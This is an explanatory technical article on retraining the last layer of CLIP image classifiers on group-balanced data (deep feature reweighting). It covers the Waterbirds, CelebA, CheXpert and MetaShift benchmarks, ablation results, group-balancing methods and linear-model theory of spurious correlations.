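# Retraining the last layer of CLIP classifiers on group-balanced data

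## CLIP classifiers and the groups they fail on

Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data can correct an image classifier that is accurate overall but unreliable on certain kinds of picture. A bird classifier, for instance, may recognise ducks on a lake but miss most ducks in a forest. The method keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new final layer on a small set of images in which every kind of picture appears equally often. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed it as deep feature reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), for networks already trained on the task. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) later tested it on CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text that OpenAI released in 2021. Unlike the networks in the 2022 paper, CLIP learned its features from general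 training on web images and captions, not from training on the task.

### From captions to a classifier

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two neural networks that each output a vector called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query to roughly balance the collection across subjects.

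Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. Each encoder's output passes through a linear projection into a space that images and texts share, and the training code then rescales it to length 1. Write $\hat u_i$ for the resulting embedding of image $i$ and $\hat t_j$ for that of text $j$. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when the two vectors point the same way. A batch gives an $N \times N$ table of these similarities, in which $N$ entries belong to true pairs and the other $N^2 - N$ to mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders to lower the loss

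$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\hat u_i\cdot\hat t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\hat u_i\cdot\hat t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\hat u_i\cdot\hat t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\hat u_j\cdot\hat t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that training also adjusts. The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $i$ out of the whole batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for text $i$. Nothing in this loss separates an object from its surroundings. If captions that mention ducks tend to accompany pictures of ponds, the pond helps with the matching, and training will tend to keep it in the embedding.

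Zero-shot classification means classifying with no training examples from the task, and it reuses the same matching. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and embeds the resulting texts once. For a new image $x$ with normalised embedding $\hat u(x)$, the score of class $k$ is

$$s_k(x) = \hat w_k\cdot\hat u(x)/\tau$$

where $\hat w_k$ is the normalised text embedding for that class. The class with the highest score wins. Now put the text embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix $\hat W$. The whole calculation becomes $s(x) = \hat W^{\top}\hat u(x)/\tau$, which is a linear map from an embedding to class scores. In other words, the zero-shot classifier is already an ordinary last layer, or head. Radford and colleagues describe it as logistic regression with normalised inputs, normalised weights and no bias term. The unusual part is the origin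 of the weights, which come out of the text encoder and not from a fit to labelled images.

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the sign of $(\hat w_{\text{water}} - \hat w_{\text{land}})\cdot\hat u(x)$, so a single direction in the embedding space determines whether CLIP labels a bird a waterbird or a landbird. If that direction also aligns with the difference between lake and forest backgrounds, CLIP can label a gull in a forest a landbird. A head with different weights would use a different direction on the same embeddings.

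Comparisons of heads depend partly on which image embeddings each head uses. The zero-shot head must use embeddings taken after the final projection, because the text embeddings exist only in the shared space. A new head can also use embeddings taken before the projection. In the large vision transformer that You and colleagues use, an embedding has 1,024 numbers before the projection and 768 after. Because the projection is linear, it must discard some directions, which a head fitted before it can still use.

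### Groups, and two kinds of accuracy

A core feature is information in the image that determines the label, such as the shape of the bird. A spurious feature is information that correlates with the label in the training data without determining it, such as whether the background is land or water. A group is all examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The groups of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are usually large, while the other two, where the background is misleading about the label, are small.

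Let $n_g$ be the number of test images in group $g$, $y_i$ the true label of image $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the predicted one. The accuracy on group $g$ is the fraction of its images that the classifier gets right:

$$A_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy combine these figures differently:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \alpha_g A_g, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g$$

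Here $\alpha_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the data, and the shares add up to 1. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Take 1,000 test images and a classifier, "head A", with these results:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| Landbirds on water | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 40 | 8 | 20% |
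| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Head A has an average accuracy of 95% but misclassifies four out of five waterbirds on land. Suppose that head B gets 36 of the 40 waterbirds on land right but makes 30 more errors than head A on landbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy is 90%, up from 20%, but its average accuracy is 94.8%, so anyone who chooses between the two by average accuracy will choose head A.

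### Ordinary training on frozen embeddings

The same preference is built into ordinary training. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over all training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

This sum weights each group by its share of the images, so a group with 1% of the images gets 1% of the weight.

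An ERM linear probe trains only the head this way. The image encoder's weights stay frozen, so the user computes the embeddings of the full, unbalanced training set once and fits a weight matrix $W$ to them. The probe has the same form as the zero-shot head, but its weights come from labelled examples of the task.

An adapter is a small two-layer network that transforms the frozen embedding before classification. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) computes the transformed embedding as $W_2^{\top}\sigma(W_1^{\top}u)$, where $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, and uses CLIP's text embeddings as the classification head. Because the transformation is nonlinear, an adapter can draw class boundaries that a linear probe cannot.

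Zhang and Ré ran 11 pretrained models, including CLIP, zero-shot on nine benchmarks and measured gaps of up to 80.7 percentage points between average and worst-group accuracy. It is not obvious why CLIP would have such gaps, since it was never trained on the skewed datasets that researchers use to study the problem and so could not have learned their particular imbalances. ERM probes and adapters narrowed the gap on some datasets and widened it on others.

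### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on CLIP comes from a handful of image datasets, of which Waterbirds is the most clearly purpose-built. To make it, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019) cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background.

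CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as a binary label, "Male". The group sizes below for both datasets come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
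| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The Waterbirds rows conflict with the DFR paper, where Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four training counts but assign them to the wrong groups. They list waterbirds on water as the largest group, with 3,498 images, and landbirds on water as the smallest, with 56. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the 56 images are waterbirds on land, and the group table in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) has the same label. The error is only in the DFR paper's description and does not affect the method.

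In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, unlike the training set, half the birds in each class are on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced them this way because the small groups would otherwise have had too few images for a reliable measurement, and they warn that a validation set in practice would normally be as skewed as the training data. The balance gives quite a large advantage to any method that uses the validation set. DFR takes its balanced images from this set, which has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

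The balanced test set also makes "average accuracy" ambiguous. A classifier that uses only the background gets every bird on its usual background right and every other bird wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Its accuracy is 50% when averaged over the test images, but 95% when each group is weighted by its share of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues use the weighted average, and Kirichenko and colleagues follow them, while *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* defines the average as a mean over classes. Average accuracies from different papers are therefore not always comparable, but worst-group accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the groups are weighted.

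In the CelebA training set, about 94% of blond people are women. Only 24% of the women are blond, so being a woman is weak evidence of blond hair, but being a man is strong evidence against it because only 2% of the men are blond. The test set has 180 blond men. If a classifier's true accuracy on them is 85%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the 642 waterbirds on land, so a lead of a point or two on CelebA is weak evidence that one method beats another.

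CheXpert contains chest X-rays taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), software extracted most of its labels from the radiologists' written reports. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned it into a group benchmark with 167,093 training, 22,280 validation and 33,419 test images. The label is "No Finding", meaning no sign of illness, and the attribute combines gender with race (White, Black or Other). Together they make twelve groups, the largest with 51,606 training images and the smallest with 506.

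Race and gender hardly predict the label in CheXpert, so calling them spurious features is a stretch. In the cohort statistics of *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), the rate of "No Finding" is 9.9% for men and 10.2% for women, and it ranges from 9.4% for White patients to 11.7% for Black patients. The bigger difficulty is that about 90% of the images show some finding, so a classifier that always predicted "ill" would be about 90% accurate but wrong on every healthy patient in every group. *Change is Hard* accordingly classifies CheXpert as a case of attribute and class imbalance, not spurious correlation. Gains on CheXpert may come more from correcting for a rare class than from ignoring a misleading cue.

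The version of MetaShift used with CLIP involves telling cats from dogs in everyday photographs, where cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. It is small, with 2,276 training, 349 validation and 874 test images, and only mildly skewed. The smallest group has 196 training images, or 8.6%, compared with 1.2% for waterbirds on land, so a retrained last layer has less to correct. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) reports cat-and-dog experiments on a balanced test set of 576 images, so its results are not directly comparable with later ones.

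### CelebA as a test of social bias

CelebA stands out among the four because its spurious attribute is demographic. Sagawa and colleagues chose it to examine whether models learn false associations between a label and traits such as gender or ethnicity, and *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes its use in similar terms. A classifier that labels a blond man "not blond" may well be treating his sex as evidence about his hair. A hiring system that treated sex as evidence of competence would make the same kind of error, with far more serious consequences.

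The resemblance is limited because the benchmark covers only one binary attribute of celebrities and one harmless question about them. None of its groups are defined by ethnicity or age. *Change is Hard* lists testing only a single attribute as a limitation, and cites earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute increased its reliance on another. A head fitted to gender-balanced data could become worse for older people, for example, and the four-group score would not show it. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained on 64 CelebA groups based on hair colour, lipstick, eyeglasses, smiling and two features of face shape, but they still scored the result on the original four groups.

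## How the last layer is retrained

A network can rely on the background to classify birds and still compute everything it needs to recognise the bird itself. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional image network. They fine-tuned a publicly available version, pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The earlier layers had captured the information about the bird, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. This suggested replacing only the last layer.

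### The original method

DFR has two stages. The first trains the whole network with ordinary ERM on the full, unbalanced training set and needs no group labels. The second freezes the encoder, discards the head, and fits a new one on a reweighting set, a much smaller set with the same number of images from every group. The reweighting set can come from the training data, but Kirichenko and colleagues recommend images that the encoder was not trained on, and they take theirs from the validation set.

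Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. One Waterbirds network had a worst-group accuracy of only 24.1% after the first stage, but still reached 88.0% with a new head.

### The procedure on frozen CLIP embeddings

With CLIP, OpenAI's pretraining replaces the first stage of DFR (ERM on the task), and the new head replaces the zero-shot head. DFR on CLIP is therefore a linear probe fitted to group-balanced data instead of the full training set.

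The pseudocode follows the description by Kirichenko and colleagues and the script `dfr_evaluate_spurious.py` from the follow-up project *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues. `V` is a set of images with class and group labels, such as a benchmark's validation set.

```
balanced(D):
    m = size of the smallest group in D
    return m random images from every group in D

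embed every image in V once with the frozen encoder
split V at random into halves A and B

S = balanced(A), standardised
for C in 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.07, 0.03, 0.01:
    fit an l1 logistic regression to S with strength C
    record its worst-group accuracy on B
keep the C with the highest worst-group accuracy

repeat 10 times:
    S = balanced(V), standardised
    fit an l1 logistic regression to S with the chosen C
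return the average of the 10 weight vectors and biases
```

The function `balanced` keeps the whole smallest group and cuts the others down to its size. In the Waterbirds validation set, the smallest groups have 133 images each, so each of the final fits uses 4 × 133 = 532 images. In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men, with 182 images, so the balanced set has 728 images out of 19,867.

Standardising means subtracting the mean of each coordinate of the embedding and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the penalty in the next one would fall more heavily on coordinates that happen to have small values, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. Let $z_i$ be the standardised embedding of image $i$, and code the two classes as $y_i = -1$ and $y_i = +1$. The fit then solves

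$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \lVert w\rVert_1 + C\sum_{i\in S}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right)$$

The sum is the usual logistic loss. The $\ell_1$ penalty, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it sets many of them to exactly zero. A smaller $C$ makes the penalty stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues wanted a sparse head because a ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features, about four times the number of images in the Waterbirds reweighting set. With so many more features than images, a head can fit the images perfectly in many ways, most of which generalise badly. In another experiment, with about 50,000 images, they used the more common $\ell_2$ penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

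The choice of $C$ is noisy. Half of the Waterbirds validation set contains only about 66 waterbirds on land, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and the script chooses $C$ from one random split. Anyone applying the method to a new dataset could repeat the split several times to reduce this noise, with very little extra computation. The final fits also use about twice as many images as the trial fits. Because $C$ multiplies a sum over images, the same $C$ makes the penalty about half as strong relative to the average loss.

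Averaging the heads is harmless because they are linear. If head $r$ has weights $w_r$ and bias $b_r$, then

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(w_r\cdot z+b_r)=\bar w\cdot z+\bar b$$

so the averaged head gives exactly the mean score of all $R$ heads and is no slower than one of them. This holds only if every head uses the same standardisation. Kirichenko and colleagues describe computing the means and standard deviations on the reweighting data, while the script computes them once on the whole validation set before the final fits, which is the safer choice. (The script also averages 20 heads, not ten.)

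Averaging also recovers some of the data that subsampling throws away. Ten random draws from the CelebA validation set cover about 4,900 different images, compared with 728 for a single draw. But every draw includes the same 182 blond men, so averaging cannot make up for a shortage in the smallest group.

At the end, the standardisation can be folded into the weights and bias. The weights become $\bar w_j/\sigma_j$ and the bias becomes $\bar b-\sum_j \bar w_j\mu_j/\sigma_j$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $j$. The result is a linear map from the raw embedding to a score.

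### The 2022 ablations

Kirichenko and colleagues tested most of these choices by changing one at a time. They used only ResNet-50s, nearly all fine-tuned on the task, and no CLIP models.

| Variant (2022, ResNet-50) | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, original head | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| DFR on held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Without the $\ell_1$ penalty | 87.7% | 86.0% |
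| One head, no averaging | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| Average of three heads | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| Reweighting set from the encoder's training data | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Same, but the encoder never saw the minority groups | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| Last residual block retrained as well | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers retrained from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet encoder, no fine-tuning on the task | 88.7% | 73.1% |

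The $\ell_1$ penalty matters most on Waterbirds, where images are scarcest. Averaging three heads instead of using one improves the CelebA result by 3.5 points, but Kirichenko and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.9 points for the two results. If blond men are still the worst group, 3.5 points is about six photographs. Beyond three heads, the results vary without a trend: 87.8% for five, 88.0% for ten and 88.4% for twenty. Averaging is worth doing because it takes little extra computation, but the exact number of heads hardly matters.

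When Kirichenko and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned the whole network on the balanced validation set, they got 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR on each. This is a fairer comparison than retraining all layers from random weights, which does very poorly mainly because it trains a ResNet-50 on only a few hundred images.

The results that matter most for CLIP compare different reweighting sets. On CelebA, a balanced subset of the training data has 1,387 images per group, over seven times as many as the validation set can supply, but retraining on it gives a worst-group accuracy 7.6 points lower than retraining on validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the encoder has already fitted the blond men in its training set, so their embeddings differ from those of blond men it has never seen. The head is then trained on one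 kind of embedding and tested on the other. When they left the blond men out of the encoder's training data and used the same images only for the head, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0%, which is good evidence for their explanation.

The evidence from Waterbirds is less clear. Leaving the minority groups out of the encoder's training data made almost no difference (89.9% against 90.2%), although plots of the features show a shift. The validation set also has more waterbirds on land than the training set, so some of the advantage of held-out data may come from having more of these examples.

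### Other ways to balance the groups

Subsampling wastes data, and there are several ways to avoid that. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss of a head with parameters $\theta$ on group $g$, and let $G$ be the number of groups. Subsampling, upsampling and loss weighting all aim to minimise the same quantity, in which every group counts equally:

$$L_{\text{bal}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}L_g(\theta)$$

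Subsampling discards images until the groups are the same size. Upsampling keeps all the images but picks each training example by choosing a group at random and then an image from that group, so images from small groups appear repeatedly. Loss weighting uses every image once per pass and multiplies its loss by a factor proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is now the number of training images in its group. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, define the same three methods for balancing classes and point out that upsampling and weighting are equivalent in expectation.

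Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, has a different target. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it for whole networks, and the last-layer version applies it to the head alone. It minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{q}\,\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1$$

In practice, training alternates between improving the head under the current group weights $q_g$ and updating those weights. The update multiplies each $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is a small step size, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A group with a high loss gains weight regardless of its size, whereas the other methods give every group the same total weight even if some are harder to classify.

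| Method | Waterbirds training images it uses | How much a waterbird on land counts |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 224 (56 per group) | The same as any other image |
| Upsampling | All 4,795 | Comes up about 62 times as often as a landbird on land |
| Loss weighting | All 4,795 | Has about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land |
| Last-layer Group DRO | All 4,795 | Depends on the group's loss, and changes during training |

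Kirichenko and colleagues found that upsampling did worse than DFR, even though it has the same target and uses more data. With validation data, upsampled heads reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 67.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. With training data the gaps were wider, at 76.5% against 90.2% on Waterbirds and 56.1% against 80.7% on CelebA. A likely reason is that a head flexible enough to fit every image has little loss left for upsampling to reweight, so the majority groups still shape it.

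The comparison is confounded because the upsampled heads were trained with ten epochs of gradient descent, while DFR also used a tuned $\ell_1$ penalty and averaging. But removing either the penalty or the averaging from DFR lowers its score on CelebA by only two or three points, so they probably do not explain the twenty-point gap.

All of these methods require a group label for each image. Some other methods don't, such as automatic feature reweighting, which gives more weight to images that the ERM model gets wrong (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023, *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*). The baseline that Zhang and Ré call DFR in their CLIP experiments also doesn't use true group labels. It balances groups inferred from zero-shot predictions, so its results do not show what can be achieved with true labels.

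### What changes when the encoder is frozen

The shift that hurt DFR on CelebA came from fitting the encoder and then the head to the same images. CLIP's encoder was never fitted to the CelebA or Waterbirds training sets. If the training and test images of a group come from the same source, their CLIP embeddings should have the same distribution, so a balanced subset of the training set should work as well as held-out data of the same size. OpenAI's web crawl may have picked up some of the original photographs, but there is no obvious reason why it would have collected training images more often than test images.

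This is an inference from how the embeddings are made. If it is right, drawing the balanced set from the training set instead of the validation set could increase it from 728 images to 5,548 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the same change would reduce it from 532 images to 224, but pooling the two sets would give 756. Some images would still have to be held out to choose the penalty, and the training images would need group labels, which the original method does not require.

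Two earlier results are indirectly relevant. Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on held-out data did not improve on ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set. So new images are not enough without better balance, at least for fine-tuned encoders. Kirichenko and colleagues mention running DFR on an ImageNet encoder without fine-tuning, with the head trained on either training or validation data. That would be closely analogous to the CLIP case, but they report a result only for the validation data.

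Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) come closest to a test on CLIP in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. They fitted five kinds of head to the same frozen features from each of four encoders: a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the task, and three encoders never trained on it, including a small version of CLIP. They fitted the DFR heads on held-out data, and the last-layer Group DRO and balanced subsampling heads on the training set.

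On CelebA, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy with the fine-tuned ResNet-50, at 85.1%, about ten points ahead of the Group DRO and subsampling heads. With CLIP and the other two encoders, last-layer Group DRO, which used training data, did best. This would be expected if held-out data matters only for an encoder fitted to the task. On Waterbirds, DFR did best with all four encoders, but its held-out set had 177 images in the smallest group, compared with 56 in the training set.

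The CelebA pattern is weak evidence, though. Octadion and colleagues had fine-tuned their ResNet-50 on only 30,000 of the 162,770 CelebA training images. More than four fifths of the training set was therefore unused in fine-tuning, just like held-out data, so the shift in features can hardly explain a ten-point gap. The heads also differ in other ways. DFR averaged ten subsamples while balanced subsampling drew one, and DFR's smallest CelebA group had 81 images, compared with 1,387 in the training set. A proper test would fit the same head to the same number of CLIP embeddings per group, once from the training set and once from the validation set.

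Freezing the encoder also prevents its features from adapting to the task, as they would during fine-tuning. In the 2022 ablations, worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on Waterbirds and 15.2 points lower on CelebA when the ImageNet encoder was not fine-tuned. ImageNet's labels name objects, so an encoder trained on them may not represent hair colour well. CLIP learned from captions, which sometimes mention hair, but a new head can only use what the frozen embedding contains.

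The case for the $\ell_1$ penalty may also be weaker on CLIP. The penalty favours heads that use few coordinates, which helps if individual coordinates correspond to meaningful features. But CLIP's training loss depends only on dot products between image and text embeddings, which don't change when both sets of embeddings are rotated together. The loss therefore doesn't tie a feature such as "has webbed feet" to a single coordinate after the projection. It would make sense to try an $\ell_2$ penalty too and choose between the two by worst-group accuracy.

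### What the new head gives up

A user can switch a zero-shot head to a new task by typing new class names, but a retrained head works only for the task it was fitted to. To add a third kind of bird to a retrained Waterbirds head, the user would need labelled pictures of it on both land and water and would have to refit the head. With $K$ classes and $A$ values of the spurious attribute, there are $K \times A$ groups, and if any group has no images, the balanced set is empty.

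The new head's probabilities also reflect how common each class is in the reweighting set, where half the people are blond, compared with about 15% in the CelebA training set. The head will therefore tend to label too many people blond in ordinary data, which probably explains part of the drop in average accuracy. Adjusting the bias $b$ would correct for the difference in class frequencies, but it would also lower accuracy on blond people, including the blond men whom the method is meant to help.

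## What theory says a balanced linear head can do

A model with only two features shows most of what group balance does to a linear head. It also shows what balance can't do.

### A model with two features

Suppose that the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and that they agree with probability $p$. In Waterbirds, $y$ would be the kind of bird and $a$ the background. The embedding consists of a core feature $x_c$ and a spurious feature $x_s$, both noisy:

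$$x_c = y + s_c\,\varepsilon_c,\qquad x_s = a + s_s\,\varepsilon_s$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are independent standard normal variables, so $s_c$ and $s_s$ are the standard deviations of the noise.

The linear discriminant is a classical linear classifier with an exact formula. It multiplies the difference between the two class means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within a class. Given $y$, the core feature has mean $y$ and variance $s_c^2$. The spurious feature has mean $(2p-1)y$, because $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Its variance is $s_s^2+4p(1-p)$, where the second term comes from the variation in $a$ itself. The two features are uncorrelated within a class, so each weight is just a difference in means divided by a variance. Up to a common scale,

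$$w_c=\frac{1}{s_c^2},\qquad w_s=\frac{2p-1}{s_s^2+4p(1-p)}$$

The head predicts the sign of $w_c x_c+w_s x_s$. The two terms tend to reinforce each other when the background matches the bird and to oppose each other when it doesn't. The accuracies on matching and mismatched images are therefore

$$A_{\text{match}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c+w_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2s_c^2+w_s^2s_s^2}}\right),\qquad A_{\text{mismatch}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c-w_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2s_c^2+w_s^2s_s^2}}\right)$$

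where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The table uses $s_c=1$ and $s_s=0.3$, which makes the background much easier to read than the bird. Its top row has the same 95% agreement as the Waterbirds training set, and the average weights the groups by their share of the data at each $p$.

| $p$ | $w_c$ | $w_s$ | Matching | Mismatched | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
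| 0.95 | 1 | 3.21 | 99.9% | 5.5% | 95.2% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.82 | 96.2% | 56.9% | 88.3% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.19 | 88.3% | 79.1% | 84.6% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Balancing the groups removes any benefit from using the background. At $p=0.5$ the background carries no information about the bird, so any weight on it only adds noise to the score. This also holds for the logistic loss that DFR uses and for any other convex loss, because adding an unrelated mean-zero term to the score cannot lower the average loss.

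Balancing does not reduce the noise in the core feature, which limits worst-group accuracy to $\Phi(1/s_c)$, or 84.1% here. No linear head on these two features can do better, since a non-zero $w_s$ always lowers accuracy in either the matching or the mismatched groups. Halving $s_c$ would raise the limit to 97.7%, as would having four independent core features that each have $s_c=1$. An embedding can therefore support a good head even if no single coordinate describes the bird well. The limit for real CLIP embeddings has to be found by experiment.

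The linear discriminant exaggerates the harm from imbalance compared with logistic regression. If $s_s=0$, the log-odds of the label are exactly $2x_c/s_c^2+a\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is what logistic regression would find with unlimited data. At $p=0.95$ and $s_c=1$, its weights are 2 on the bird and 2.94 on the background, and its accuracy on mismatched images is 32%. The linear discriminant would put 4.74 times as much weight on the background as on the bird and get nearly all of these images wrong. With balanced data the two methods agree.

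*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for embeddings of any dimension. The proof assumes that all four groups have the same covariance and symmetric distributions, that the two classes are equally common, and that changing the background shifts the mean embedding by the same amount for both classes. It also assumes that the core and spurious shifts are orthogonal after accounting for the noise. With unlimited data and squared loss, subsampling and loss weighting then give the same worst-group accuracy, which is at least as high as ERM's.

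Their theorem also covers errors in the group labels, which can do a lot of damage even when they are rare. Suppose that 5% of the images have a mismatched background and that annotators mislabel 5% of all backgrounds. Errors among the other 95% of images then create as many false mismatches as there are correctly labelled real ones, so half of the images labelled as minority belong to the majority groups. Stromberg and colleagues' formula for the true composition after subsampling implies that background and bird still agree in about 75% of the "balanced" set. In the two-feature model, worst-group accuracy would be about 66% instead of 84%. Data that are already balanced, such as the Waterbirds validation set, avoid this problem because the errors in the two directions cancel.

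### When a head can fit every image

All of this assumes unlimited data, but a balanced set can have fewer images than the embedding has dimensions. The Waterbirds reweighting set has 532 images, while the large CLIP encoder's embeddings have 768 dimensions even after the projection. Fitting $n$ images exactly means solving $n$ equations $w\cdot z_i=y_i$ for the $d$ entries of $w$. If the embeddings are linearly independent, which is typical when $n\le d$, there is a solution for any labels, even random ones, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the head uses the bird.

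When many heads fit the training data perfectly, the training procedure determines which one is learned. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that loss weights don't affect the outcome if training runs long enough without a regularization penalty. With squared loss, each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training embeddings to the weight vector, and only one vector reachable this way fits every label. Training therefore converges to that vector whatever the loss weights are, although they affect the path it takes.

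With logistic loss there is no endpoint, because scaling up a perfect head always lowers the loss further. The weight vector grows forever, but its direction settles on the maximum-margin classifier, which puts the closest training image as far from the boundary as possible:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\;\min_i\; y_i\,(w\cdot z_i)$$

Loss weights don't appear in this formula. For an image with a large margin $m=y_i(w\cdot z_i)$, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, so multiplying it by 62 (the relative weight of a waterbird on land) has the same effect as reducing $m$ by $\log 62\approx 4.1$. This reduction is significant when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500.

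The result extends to Group DRO as long as its changing group weights settle at positive values. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model of 784 parameters and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, loss weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same model weights under squared loss. A small $\ell_2$ penalty made no difference. A penalty 100 times larger led the three methods to different model weights, but it kept the training loss from reaching zero.

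Subsampling still works in this regime because it deletes images along with the constraints they place on the margin. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain the difference by counting how many images a head must memorise. They add many pure-noise coordinates to the two-feature model, so that the head can fit any single image through that image's own noise. Each image fitted this way lengthens the weight vector, and the maximum-margin classifier is the shortest vector that fits every image with a margin of at least 1.

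A head that uses the background has to memorise only the mismatched images. A head that uses the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird feature is too noisy, which is a roughly constant share of the dataset. When mismatched images are rare and the background is clear, the background head has the smaller norm, so training favours it. Subsampling removes most of the matching images, and with them most of the images that the bird head would have to memorise.

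The formal theorem assumes extreme conditions. The mismatched groups must contain at least 100 images, and the matching groups at least 2,000 times as many, so at least 200,000. The spurious feature must also have very little noise, and the core feature must have a noise variance of at least 1. Under these conditions, the worst-group error is at least 2/3 when there are enough noise coordinates, with or without loss weights. With no noise coordinates, a loss-weighted head can have a worst-group error below 1/4 at the same imbalance.

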